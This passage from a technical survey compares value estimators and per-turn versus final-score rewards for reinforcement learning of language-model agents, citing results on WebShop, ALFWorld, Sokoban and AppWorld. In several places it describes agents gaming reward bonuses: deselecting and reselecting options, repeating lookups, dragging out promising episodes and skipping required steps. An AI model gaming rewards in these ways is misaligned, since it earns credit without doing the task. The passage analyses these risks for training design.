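| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The differences on WebShop are small. Turn-PPO also changes the policy's update by clipping the probability of a whole output instead of each token's, so it's unclear from the table how much of the gain came from the estimator. In both versions of PPO, training could stall or diverge unless the estimator's learning rate was roughly five to ten times the policy's. PPO did best with a single attempt per task, whereas GRPO benefited from more. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the estimator generalizes better when each batch covers more tasks.

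VETTA combines the two designs. Two value heads share its two-block network, one predicting the return once per turn and the other before each generated token. Chen and colleagues trained all three kinds of agent on Sokoban and on ScienceWorld:

| Success rate | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, reward only at the end | 35.4% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
| Sokoban, with rewards along the way | 29.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
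| ScienceWorld | 40.6% | 50.7% | 52.2% |

Most of the improvement comes with moving from tokens to turns. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop. Turn-PPO came close on ALFWorld with 94.3%, and token-level PPO came close on WebShop with 74.8%, so turns are not always the better unit. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VETTA beat the next-best method by 5.8 points on ALFWorld and 6.4 on WebShop. The error margins reflect repeated tests of the same trained weights, not repeated training runs, so leads of one or two points are uncertain.

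VETTA gives token $j$ of turn $t$ the advantage

$$A_{t,j} = A_t^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{t,j}^{\text{token}} - \overline{A_t^{\text{token}}}\right)$$

where the bar marks the average over the tokens of that turn. The turn advantage sets the average credit for the output, and the part in brackets only moves credit between its tokens. On WebShop, leaving out the subtraction lowered the success rate from 72.8% to 55.0%. The weight $\alpha$ matters as much, and its best value depends on the task. Raising it from 1 to 3 increased success on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8%, but reduced it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%.

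The two heads also affect each other through the layers they share. When the policy used only token advantages, training the turn head alongside the token head raised success on WebShop from 44.8% to 67.4%. When it used only turn advantages, training the token head as well lowered success from 68.0% to 59.8%. Separate heads on a shared network still did better (72.8%) than a single head for both values (65.0%) or two independent networks (58.4%).

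VETTA sets the token-level discount and $\lambda$ to 1, so every token in a turn has the same observed return, and that return cancels out of the bracket. The bracket then equals the average token prediction minus the prediction at token $j$. If the estimator predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 before the three tokens of a short output, the brackets are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2. The credit that VETTA moves between tokens comes entirely from differences between the estimator's predictions.

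### Starting from an untrained value head

A new value head makes arbitrary predictions, which can push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose it predicts 0.2 before the malformed command at turn 2 and 0.6 after the error message. With $\lambda = 0$, the malformed command has an advantage of +0.4, and PPO makes it more likely. With $\lambda = 1$, its advantage is the final score minus the first prediction, $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The same 0.2 would be subtracted for any other output at that point, so the error adds noise without favouring one output over another.

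Noise alone can still do lasting damage. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, used $\lambda = 1$ throughout and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several tasks, including a version of Sudoku in which the agent fills one cell per turn. On Sudoku, the ordinary estimator led to worse results than the group average that GRPO uses. They then tried a mixed baseline,

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho\,\hat V(h)$$

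in which $b_{\text{group}}$ is the average score of the other attempts at the task. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, and after each batch the trainer moves it towards the value that would have predicted the scores best. Of the four tasks, Sudoku ended with the highest weight on the estimator, although the estimator had done worst there when used alone. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that its poor early predictions had held the policy back, and that the agent never caught up. The mixed baseline recovered much of the loss on Sudoku but still fell short of the group average.

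Value pretraining is a more direct solution. The trainer freezes the policy, lets it attempt many tasks and updates only the estimator on the resulting scores. Because the policy is fixed, the correct value of each history doesn't change, so the estimator has a stable target. Policy updates begin once the estimator's predictions are useful. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) lists value pretraining among the changes to PPO used to train an agent that operates computers and phones through their graphical interfaces. The agent scored 47.5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and 73.3 on its mobile counterpart, AndroidWorld. The system also included many other changes, such as new data and environments, so these scores don't measure what value pretraining contributed.

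There is no settled length for this stage. Venkatraman and colleagues used only 20 estimator updates, to keep the number of episodes similar in their comparison with the group average, and they expect a longer stage to help. They also point out that an estimator trained on one frozen policy may fit that policy too closely and adapt badly when the policy changes. They suggest pretraining on episodes from several policies to address this, but did not test it.

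Once both networks are training, the order of the steps matters. ArCHer-PPO updates the estimator first and then recomputes the advantages, so that the policy learns from the latest predictions. Venkatraman and colleagues compute an episode's advantages before the estimator trains on that episode. Training on the episode first can push its advantages toward 0. For example, if the estimator had memorized the shopping episode's score, it would predict 1 at every turn, and all six advantages would be 0. The estimator won't memorize much from a single small update, but the risk grows with every further pass over the same episodes.

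### Nearly equal values within one output

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, describe a failure they call value flattening, which occurred despite a 20-batch warm-up of the estimator. They took 64 responses to maths problems and ran 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 intermediate points in every response to measure the chance of success. That chance often jumped between neighbouring points, while the estimator's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. During training, the estimator got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions within a response became more alike. PPO then gives nearly the same credit to every token, which is what GRPO does without an estimator.

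Their first explanation starts from the labels, which all equal $R$ when $\gamma = \lambda = 1$. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the predictions at the $n$ positions of a response and $m$ is their average, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{(R-p_1)^2 + \dots + (R-p_n)^2}{n} = (R-m)^2 + \frac{(p_1-m)^2 + \dots + (p_n-m)^2}{n}$$

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the response. For predictions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 and a score of 1, the error of 0.18 consists of 0.16 from the gap between the average prediction of 0.6 and the score, and 0.02 from the variance. The estimator could remove the 0.02 by predicting 0.6 at every token, even if the chance of success rose before the last token.

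This identity can't be the whole explanation, because expected squared error is still lowest at the true value of each history. A network with enough data and capacity would therefore learn the jumps despite the penalty. In practice, most histories appear only once in training, and the network has to generalize from similar ones. The second explanation is that neighbouring histories, which differ by a single token, push the estimator's weights in nearly the same direction, as Li, Yan and colleagues found. A long response therefore produces thousands of almost identical updates, all towards one score.

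Their remedy is to train the estimator at only three positions, located 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, with a fourth at 95% if the response is long. The estimator still predicts a value at every token. Its squared error against the measured chances of success fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three positions. The policies improved as well:

| Average score on seven maths benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | PPO with sparse training of the estimator |
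|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |

The spacing and coverage of the positions seem to matter more than the variance penalty alone. With three random positions, the smaller model scored 36.6, below ordinary PPO, even though the variance penalty covered just as few predictions. Using 16 or 64 positions removed most of the gain. The position near the end also cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%.

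The evidence for value flattening comes from maths problems and from FrozenLake, a grid game in which predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew, but neither involves a language-model agent. A turn-level estimator already trains on a few well-separated positions, which may partly explain why it does well in agent tasks. With $\gamma = 1$, however, the identity also applies to its six predictions in the shopping episode. Value flattening could also explain why Ren and colleagues found that most of the variation in one search agent's value predictions lay between turns. They measured predictions, so an estimator that is flat within each output would produce the same pattern even if the true values varied within it.

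### Ranking possible next actions

An estimator can also fail at comparing alternatives. VinePPO, a 2024 method for maths problems, replaced the value network with estimates of intermediate values from fresh continuations. Gao and colleagues cite it among earlier papers in which learned values ranked candidate next steps at close to chance. They repeated the test with an agent in ALFWorld. At randomly chosen points, they executed different candidate actions in copies of the environment and ran three continuations from each result. An estimator trained with PPO ordered 57% of 195 pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

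Noise in the measurement limits this figure. If one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%, running three continuations of each will often put them in the wrong order. For pairs like this, even a perfect estimator would agree with the measured order only about 63% of the time when the two results differ. Most pairs in the test were probably close, since the median gap between the estimator's two predictions was 0.008. In the quarter of pairs with the largest predicted gaps, the estimator matched the measured order 71% of the time. In 12 pairs, one action had succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the estimator ranked 11 of those pairs correctly.

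The estimator was also far more useful than you would expect from the 57% figure. Gao and colleagues had the agent propose four actions at each step, tried each in a copy of the environment and carried out the one that led to the highest predicted value. This raised the success rate to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% when the agent took the action it had proposed most often. Checking only whether an action immediately completed the task gave 59.5%, so most of the gain came from judging unfinished episodes. An agent in ALFWorld makes dozens of choices, many of which hardly affect the outcome. An estimator can rank the actions at random for those choices and still help if it ranks them well for the few that matter.

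For training, Gao and colleagues replace the copies of the environment with a second model that predicts the reply to each candidate. They give a comparison more weight if earlier comparisons with similar gaps agreed with real outcomes. Their success rate was 87.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for PPO, and 52.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 39.3% for PPO.

### Learning the advantage without the value

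Predicting the expected score may be unnecessary if training only requires knowing which actions are better. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWEET-RL* that estimating how much an action helps may be easier for a language model than estimating the future return. In their main task, an agent writes a Python function for a simulated user who answers questions about missing details. The conversation lasts up to ten rounds, and the agent succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests.

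They train an advantage model on pairs of attempts at the same task, one with a higher final score (+) than the other (−). The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_t \hat A(h_t^+, a_t^+) - \beta\sum_t \hat A(h_t^-, a_t^-)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\beta$ a scaling factor. The loss falls as the summed advantages of the better attempt rise above those of the worse one. If the environment's replies are predictable, the true advantage of each action is the change in value it causes. Over an episode these changes add up to $R - V(h_1)$, the final score minus the value at the start. Both attempts start from the same task, so $V(h_1)$ cancels when the loss subtracts one sum from the other, and the model never has to learn how hard the task is. But the loss constrains only the sums. The model has to work out which turn deserves the credit by comparing many episodes, just as a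 value estimator does.

The advantage model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer instead of adding a value head. An output's advantage is how much more probable the trained model makes each token than a frozen copy does, averaged over the output's tokens. To train the policy, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 possible outputs per turn and rank them by advantage. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO) to make an output from the upper half more likely and one from the lower half less likely.

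With an 8-billion-parameter model, 40.4% of the functions passed all tests, compared with 34.4% for a version of DPO that compares whole attempts and uses no estimator. Replacing the language model's output layer with a value head gave 36.2%. That variant still learned advantages, so the 4.2-point difference reflects the form of the output, not the choice between values and advantages. In a separate test, the advantage model was better than a value function at selecting among sampled outputs, but the value function also used a new output head, so the test doesn't show which difference was responsible. All the training used a fixed set of 15,000 recorded conversations, and an estimator in PPO, which keeps receiving new episodes, may generalize better. With only 3,000 conversations, the advantage model did worse than the simpler DPO.

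### Estimators that see what the agent cannot

During training, the developer often has information that the agent lacks, such as the reference solution. The agent can't use it, since it won't be available later, but the estimator exists only to help with training. Venkatraman and colleagues show when it may see such information, which they call privileged. Let $b(h,z)$ be a baseline that depends on the history $h$ and on hidden information $z$. Subtracting it from the return changes the average policy update by an amount proportional to

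$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)\; b(h,z) = b(h,z)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = b(h,z)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

where $\nabla$ is the slope with respect to the policy's weights. The probabilities of all possible outputs always add up to 1, so their total has no slope, and the baseline has no effect on the average update whatever it contains. The calculation requires that $z$ reveal nothing about which output the agent will choose beyond what the history already reveals. A reference answer meets this condition, as do other attempts at the same task and their scores. The final score of the same attempt does not, and neither do the environment's later replies in it, because both depend on the agent's choice.

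Suppose the shop sells two similar shoes and only one is waterproof, but the product pages don't show which. After the agent has picked one, an ordinary estimator can only predict 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, selecting the colour, selecting the fit and buying then all get an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, depending on which shoe the agent has already picked. If the estimator's input also includes which shoe is waterproof, it predicts 1 or 0 once the agent has picked, so those later commands get an advantage of 0. Picking the shoe gets the same advantage with either estimator.

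Venkatraman and colleagues compared estimators with and without hidden information in four settings, with two or three training runs each. In two settings, which used a collection of reasoning puzzles, the informed estimator saw the correct answer. In Sudoku it saw the solved grid, and in a task of predicting a program's inputs or outputs it saw three other attempts and their scores. The informed estimator led to higher rewards in all four settings, with the largest gain on Sudoku, where it can compare a half-filled grid with the solution, while an ordinary estimator practically has to solve the puzzle to judge the grid. On the program task, the ordinary estimator did slightly worse than the group average and the informed one did better, even though GRPO also collects everything the informed one saw. Using an estimator required 16 more GPUs than using the group average.

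SWEET-RL's advantage model is also given the reference solution and relies heavily on it. Without the solution, the success rate fell from 40.4% to 31.2%, below the 34.4% achieved with no estimator. Zhou and colleagues use the model to rank outputs, not as a baseline, so the proof above doesn't cover their method. Suppose the agent can either guess a missing detail, with a 60% chance of being right, or ask the user, with a 90% chance of success. With the solution as input, the model can distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, so it would rank guessing above asking in 60% of tasks. Training on those rankings could teach the agent to guess even though asking succeeds more often.

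## Why the final score is often preferred to a reward for each turn

A value estimator has to work out from one late score which turns mattered. Per-turn rewards, given before the episode ends, can make this easier. In the shopping task, the agent might receive 0.2 for each requested option it selects. Many developers still train on the final score alone, mainly because they worry that per-turn rewards can change which behaviour earns the most. They can also cite theory about how much can be learned from a final score, and measurements of the drawbacks of step-level rewards. Each of these arguments depends on conditions that some agent tasks don't meet.

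### Bonuses that change the best behaviour

Suppose a shop sells two shoes that might suit the customer. Shoe A has buttons for colour and fit, but its page is vague about waterproofing, and an agent that chooses it succeeds 70% of the time. Shoe B comes only in the requested colour and fit, so there is nothing to select, and an agent that chooses it succeeds 90% of the time. If the only reward is a final score of 1 or 0, B returns 0.9 on average and A returns 0.7, so B is the better choice. With a bonus of 0.2 for each requested option selected, A returns 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 on average, while B still returns 0.9. Training now favours A, so the success rate falls while the average reward rises. If the bonus is available more than once, the agent can also increase its reward by deselecting the colour and selecting it again.

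In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this problem, known as potential-based shaping. The trainer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state, for example a rough measure of progress. A turn that takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the bonuses from turn $t$ to the end are added up, each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

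$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\right] = \gamma^{T-t+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

The trainer sets the potential to 0 once the episode is over, so the sum is $-\Phi(s_t)$. This amount depends only on the state before the agent's choice at turn $t$, so the choice can't affect it. All action values therefore shift equally and stay in the same order. In the example, with $\gamma = 1$, the potential could be 0.2 for each requested option currently selected. Selecting the colour and fit of shoe A would still earn 0.4, but the purchase would end the episode and subtract 0.4. Deselecting a requested option would subtract the 0.2 earned by selecting it.

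This cancellation also limits what a safe bonus can achieve. The state value shifts by the same amount as the action values, so the true advantages don't change. In group-relative training on whole episodes, the bonus has no effect at all, because every attempt at a task starts from the same state and collects the same total. It does have an effect in PPO when $\lambda$ is below 1. Adding $F$ to the reward gives

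$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\left[\hat V(h_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\right] - \left[\hat V(h_t) + \Phi(s_t)\right]$$

which is the same as adding $\Phi$ to each of the estimator's predictions. This can help early in training, when the estimator has learned little and a rough measure of progress may be the better guess.

Bonuses of other kinds can be safe too. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact requirement. Let $B_S(h)$ be the set of actions that lead to the highest achievable return from history $h$ under a per-turn reward scheme $S$, and $B_R(h)$ the corresponding set for the final score $R$. According to their Proposition 5.1, training on $S$ is safe in this sense exactly when the first set lies inside the second, whatever the history:

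$$B_S(h) \subseteq B_R(h)$$

This ordering condition nearly restates the goal, but it is useful because it applies to cumulative returns rather than single rewards. A step can earn a misleading reward without harm as long as the best action still has the highest average return. In the shop, a bonus of $b$ per option gives A an average return of $0.7 + 2b$, so B still ranks first if $b$ is below 0.1. The trainer would have to know both chances of success to find that limit, whereas potential-based shaping does not require knowing them.

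Wu and colleagues tested the ordering condition on a small task whose best policy they could compute exactly. The agent gives up some reward for each noisy clue about a hidden target, then names the target. Small Transformers trained on the final score came close to the best policy, while those rewarded for the immediate gain in certainty behaved more like a rule that looks only one step ahead. A potential-shaped step reward kept the agent close to the best policy. When the researchers raised the weight of later progress in the credit for the current action from 0.5 to 0.7, the condition came to hold in most test histories, and the agents switched from the one-step rule to the best policy. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same contrast between final-score and one-step rewards. The researchers wrote the step rewards by hand and told the agent how reliable each clue was,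 so the results don't show how often rewards for real agents break the condition.

### How much a final score can reveal

If one number per episode contains too little information, a distorted per-turn reward might still be worth having. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that it contains almost enough. In their setting, a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ has produced a set $\mathcal{D}$ of episodes with $H$ steps each, and the learner knows only each episode's total reward. From a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, it picks the function $\hat r$ whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

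$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the same quantity under the learned rewards, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. The coverage coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the two policies reach that state and take that action there. The learner can pass $\hat r$ to any offline algorithm designed for step rewards, but this adds an error of this form.

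Learning a reward for each turn from final scores could fail because errors in the learned rewards could cancel. Suppose $\hat r$ gives 0.2 too much to one route to a product page and 0.2 too little to what the agent usually does on that page. The total for those episodes is correct. But if other episodes reach the page by a different route and then continue in the same way, their totals will be wrong, and the error will show up in the fit. The proof relies on episodes crossing in this way, which is why the bound contains the coverage of single states and actions instead of whole episodes. The difference can be large because probability ratios multiply over an episode. If $\pi$ is twice as likely as $\pi_{\text{off}}$ to take each of ten actions, the ratio for the whole episode is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

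Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from final scores is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the episode length $H$. Those factors can still be large. In the worst case, if episodes are ten times as long, keeping the same bound takes a thousand times as many of them.

The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function, that the episodes are independent samples from one policy, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a language-model agent, the last assumption generally requires the state to be the whole transcript. Two episodes rarely share a transcript beyond the first turns, so they rarely cross at later states, where the errors would be exposed. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single states becomes coverage of whole episodes when the state contains the full text,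 so the bound loses its main advantage for most agents.

The theorem also compares two ways of observing the same reward. In a task with only a final score, the true reward of every earlier turn is 0, and revealing those zeros would teach the learner nothing. Developers want a per-turn reward that estimates how much the turn helped. The paper proves that the advantages of any policy $\mu$ are a safe choice, because along the episodes of another policy $\pi$ they add up on average to $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$. Since $J(\mu)$ is a constant, the policy that maximizes this sum also maximizes the original reward. In a deterministic environment with $\gamma = 1$, the advantage is $r + V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s)$, which is potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential. The action value $Q^\mu$ is not safe, and the paper constructs a case in which using it as the reward leads to a worse policy.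 With $Q^\mu$ as the reward in an agent task, a turn with a 90% chance of eventual success would earn about 0.9, so an agent could earn more by dragging out a promising episode than by finishing it.

The theory is less favourable to final scores when agents collect new episodes as they learn, as they usually do. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns a nearly optimal policy from final scores, using a number of episodes that grows with $H^3$ and with a measure of the variety of situations that different policies can reach. But they also construct a two-step problem in which learning from final scores takes a number of episodes exponential in $d$, the number of reward parameters, whereas learning from step rewards takes roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. They also show that the offline method of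 fitting a reward model first can fail completely when the agent explores, because the agent may never visit the situations where the model is wrong. Final scores can therefore be sufficient when the data cover the task well, but this is not guaranteed for an agent exploring a large environment.

### The price of scoring every step

Even a well-designed step reward may not justify the extra tokens it requires. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested one on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited each of the six segments with the change in the share of continuations that succeeded. The continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO completed 584 updates, compared with 50 when using the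 step reward.

| Compared at equal | Accuracy with the step reward, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

The deficit is smaller at equal training time than at equal tokens because continuations can be generated in large batches and the model doesn't train on them. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. In a further test with longer solutions, none of four variants beat GRPO at equal training time.

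Singh and colleagues also tried a low-compute value estimator, a linear model that predicts success from the language model's activations and generates no extra tokens. Subtracting its predictions from the final score did 0.7 points better at equal tokens but 0.7 points worse at equal training time. A similar predictor was more useful for choosing problems. Training on problems with a predicted success rate near one half gained 0.8 points at equal tokens and 0.5 at equal training time.

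These results are for single answers of a few hundred tokens, and the main ones come from one small model, though three others with up to 4 billion parameters also lost 8 to 10 points at equal tokens. The balance could shift either way on agent tasks, which contain more decisions to tell apart but also require each continuation to run the environment. Restarting from only a few turns per episode, as in *How Much, Then Where*, limits the number of these runs. The compute argument against per-turn rewards applies only to those that need continuations or a large judging model. A rule that checks whether a search returned any results, for example, takes almost no compute.

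### Turn rewards from rules and judges

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests such rules on a deliberately short task, in which the agent can search Wikipedia once and must then answer a question. The search turn earns 0.2 if the tool runs without an error and another 0.5 if a correct answer appears in the results. With GRPO and a reward only for the final answer and its format, the agent never learned to use the search tool. When the search rewards were included in the episode's total, the agent gave the exact answer to 33% of questions. When they were credited to the search turn itself, it gave the exact answer to 50%. Both schemes use the same kinds of reward, so most of the gain from 33% to 50% seems to come from where the reward is placed.

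In a revised version of the paper, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that could take up to four turns. A 120-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer acted as a judge. It scored each turn before the last for its format and for useful search results, with a deduction for the number of searches so far. PPO with these scores answered 44.7% of questions correctly across seven data sets, compared with 43.2% for PPO with the final score alone. The 43.2% figure comes from another team's published model, so the two agents may also differ in other ways. The judge had its largest effect on format, which was correct in 99.9% of episodes, compared with 89.5%for the other agent.

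Some trainers split each episode into separate examples, one per turn, and train on each with its own reward. In the same paper, adding turn rewards in this set-up lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 29.3%. The agent often earned high rewards for its searches and then gave a wrong answer. The objective resembles the one-step reward in Wu and colleagues' experiment, since an early turn no longer gets credit for what happens later.

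On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, PPO solved 65.6% of puzzles with rewards at each turn, 50.8% when those rewards were added up and given at the end, and 38.3% with the final score alone. Each puzzle had a single box, so the bonus for pushing a box onto its target arrived in the same turn as the reward for success. The only earlier signals were a reward for correct format and a small penalty for each step with the puzzle unsolved. Better use of these two signals was apparently enough to improve the results, at least in episodes of no more than three turns.

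### Progress that the environment can check

A well-formed search can still be useless. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards changes in the environment. It uses AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent might have to move a wake-up alarm and switch off the others. Executable checks on the final state determine whether the agent has succeeded. ProCredit runs the same checks after each turn during training, measures progress $\Phi_t$ as the share that pass, and gives the turn a reward of $0.5(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$. A turn that undoes earlier work gets a negative reward.

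The table applies this to the shopping episode, assuming that four checks (waterproofing, price, colour and fit) can run on the page the agent has open.

| Turn | Checks passed afterwards | Progress reward | Return from this turn on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2. Malformed command | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3. Open the product page | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 4. Select the colour | 3 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
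| 5. Select the fit | 4 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 6. Buy | 4 | 0 | 1 |

ProCredit subtracts the average return over all turns of all attempts at the task from each return, then adds the usual group-relative advantage, computed from each attempt's total reward. Within an episode, the credit for a turn therefore exceeds the credit for the next turn by exactly the progress made in the earlier one. The malformed command still gets as much credit as opening the right product page, because all the progress comes after both. Distinguishing them would require either a baseline that depends on the history, such as a value estimator, or a penalty for the error. If the checks could examine only completed orders, all four would pass at turn 6, every return would be 1.5, and every turn in the episode would get the same credit.

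Progress acts as a potential, but ProCredit doesn't reset it to 0 at the end of an episode. An episode's total reward is therefore its final score plus half its final progress, which is 1.5 for a success and less than 0.5 for any failure. No policy can earn more than one that always succeeds, but if no policy always succeeds, the total reward can rank policies differently than the final score does. For example, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time and passes 80% of the checks when it fails would earn 1.17 on average, more than the 1.125 of a policy that succeeds 75% of the time and passes no checks when it fails.

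Ma, Zhu and colleagues trained models of three sizes, with three runs for each method:

| AppWorld tasks completed | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final score only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Best method with the final score only | 67.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| GRPO, final progress added to the score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| ProCredit | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| ProCredit with γ = 0.95 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |

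Adding progress to the episode's score helped little. Crediting progress to the turn where it occurred helped more, consistent with the results on the Wikipedia task. This benefit was largest for the smallest model and almost disappeared for the largest, although the largest model still gained 1.4 points on a harder test set with unfamiliar apps. Discounting hurt performance more than progress rewards improved it, because it favours short solutions and the agents learned to skip steps, including steps that the harder tasks required.

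### Groups in which every attempt fails

When every attempt in a group fails, group-relative training on final scores gives no gradient because the scores are all equal. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, trained a voice agent with 30 billion parameters on customer-service tasks, in which one misheard digit is enough to make an attempt fail. With four attempts per task, 84% of groups gave no gradient under the final score alone. Adding 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracting 0.1 for each failed one reduced this to 0.4%, because four failed attempts could now receive different scores, such as 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1.

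A value estimator does not solve this problem, because if every attempt fails, its correct prediction is 0 everywhere and the advantages are also 0. Discarding such groups and sampling new ones takes a lot of compute, and in Singh and colleagues' maths experiments this method scored 1.8 points lower than plain GRPO for the same number of tokens.

However, a gradient is useful only if it favors actions that advance the task. An agent that looks up the same record three times earns 0.3 without getting any closer to the goal, and Fan and colleagues note that their bonus is not potential-based. Their agent doesn't seem to have exploited the bonus. On τ-Voice, a separately built benchmark, its success rate rose from 24% to 53% after training, while the average number of turns fell from 26 to 24 and unauthorized changes to the database fell from 23% to 10% of tasks. These figures compare the trained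 agent with the untrained one, so they don't show how much the bonus contributed beyond what training on the final score alone would have achieved. ProCredit's checks rank failures more reliably, but they can't rank all of them. The failed attempts differed in progress in 55% of all-fail groups for the 4-billion-parameter model and in 39% for the 9-billion-parameter one.

### When each is the better choice

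Per-turn rewards are easiest to justify when the environment can check progress directly. The trainer needs access to the environment's state during training, and the checks must pass at different turns. A coding agent with many independent tests may meet both conditions. Even then, the trainer should reward the change in progress, so that the agent can't gain anything by undoing and repeating a step. The total bonus should also be small enough that a failed attempt never scores higher than a successful one. Per-turn rewards will help most when the agent still fails most attempts.

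If the agent already succeeds in some attempts at most tasks, the trainer can compare attempts by their final scores, and a per-turn reward adds less. The final score is also safer when nothing in the environment shows whether a turn helped. For example, a search that finds nothing useful may still help a research agent rule out a wrong answer, and a page full of relevant text may lead it to a wrong answer. To reward such turns, the trainer would have to spend compute on continuations or rely on a learned step scorer, which the agent can learn to exploit.

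## What counts as an invalid action and what the environment does next

Trainers who otherwise rely on the final score often add a penalty for invalid actions, which requires a rule for deciding which outputs are invalid. How the environment responds to an invalid output also affects how much the error lowers the final score, even if the trainer sets no penalty.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example in the shop | What it takes to detect it |
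|---|---|---|
| Parse error | choose[Harbour Trail Shoe (closing bracket missing) | The text |
| Schema error | purchase[Harbour Trail Shoe], when the shop has no purchase command | The text and the list of commands |
| State error | choose[Buy] on the results page | The text, the list of commands and the current page |
| Execution error | A correct search that times out | Running the command |

Parse, schema and state errors are invalid actions, whereas an execution error follows a valid action. Published categories often mix these types. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines an invocation issue as a call that violates the tool's specification, such as one missing a required parameter, but also includes invocation errors that the tool reports. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) groups persistent syntax errors with searches that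 run correctly but find nothing, provided the agent fails to recover. Error rates are therefore hard to compare across papers.

Simple rules can often separate the categories. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), agents move objects between bins, and scripts label the errors from the environment's logs. The scripts distinguish format errors from state errors, such as a move involving a bin the agent can't reach. State errors can persist in models that write well-formed calls. *CostBench* (2025), a test of travel planning, found that attempts to use inaccessible tools were the most severe kind of failed call, and attributed failed calls to the models' limited awareness of their own progress.

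Execution errors may result from useful exploration. A coding agent with a bug report will often run the program to reproduce the crash, because the error message shows where to look. Penalizing every failed command would discourage this. The agent also can't always know that a command will fail, whereas it can usually avoid parse and schema errors by following the instructions in its prompt. Some execution errors have nothing to do with the agent's choices, such as those caused by the failing services, changed schemas and exceeded rate limits that *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists.

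### Strict and relaxed parsing

*T2PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage check for outputs with tagged reasoning and a tagged command. A strict parser requires exactly one opening and one closing tag for each part, and rejects characters from other languages. If an output fails, a relaxed parser looks for the first command field and ignores everything else.

| Output | Strict parser | Relaxed parser | What the system stores | Penalty |
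|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and command, both correctly tagged | Accepts | Not needed | The command | No |
| Untagged reasoning, tagged command | Rejects | Accepts | The command, with a format warning | Yes |
| No command field | Rejects | Rejects | A placeholder | Yes |

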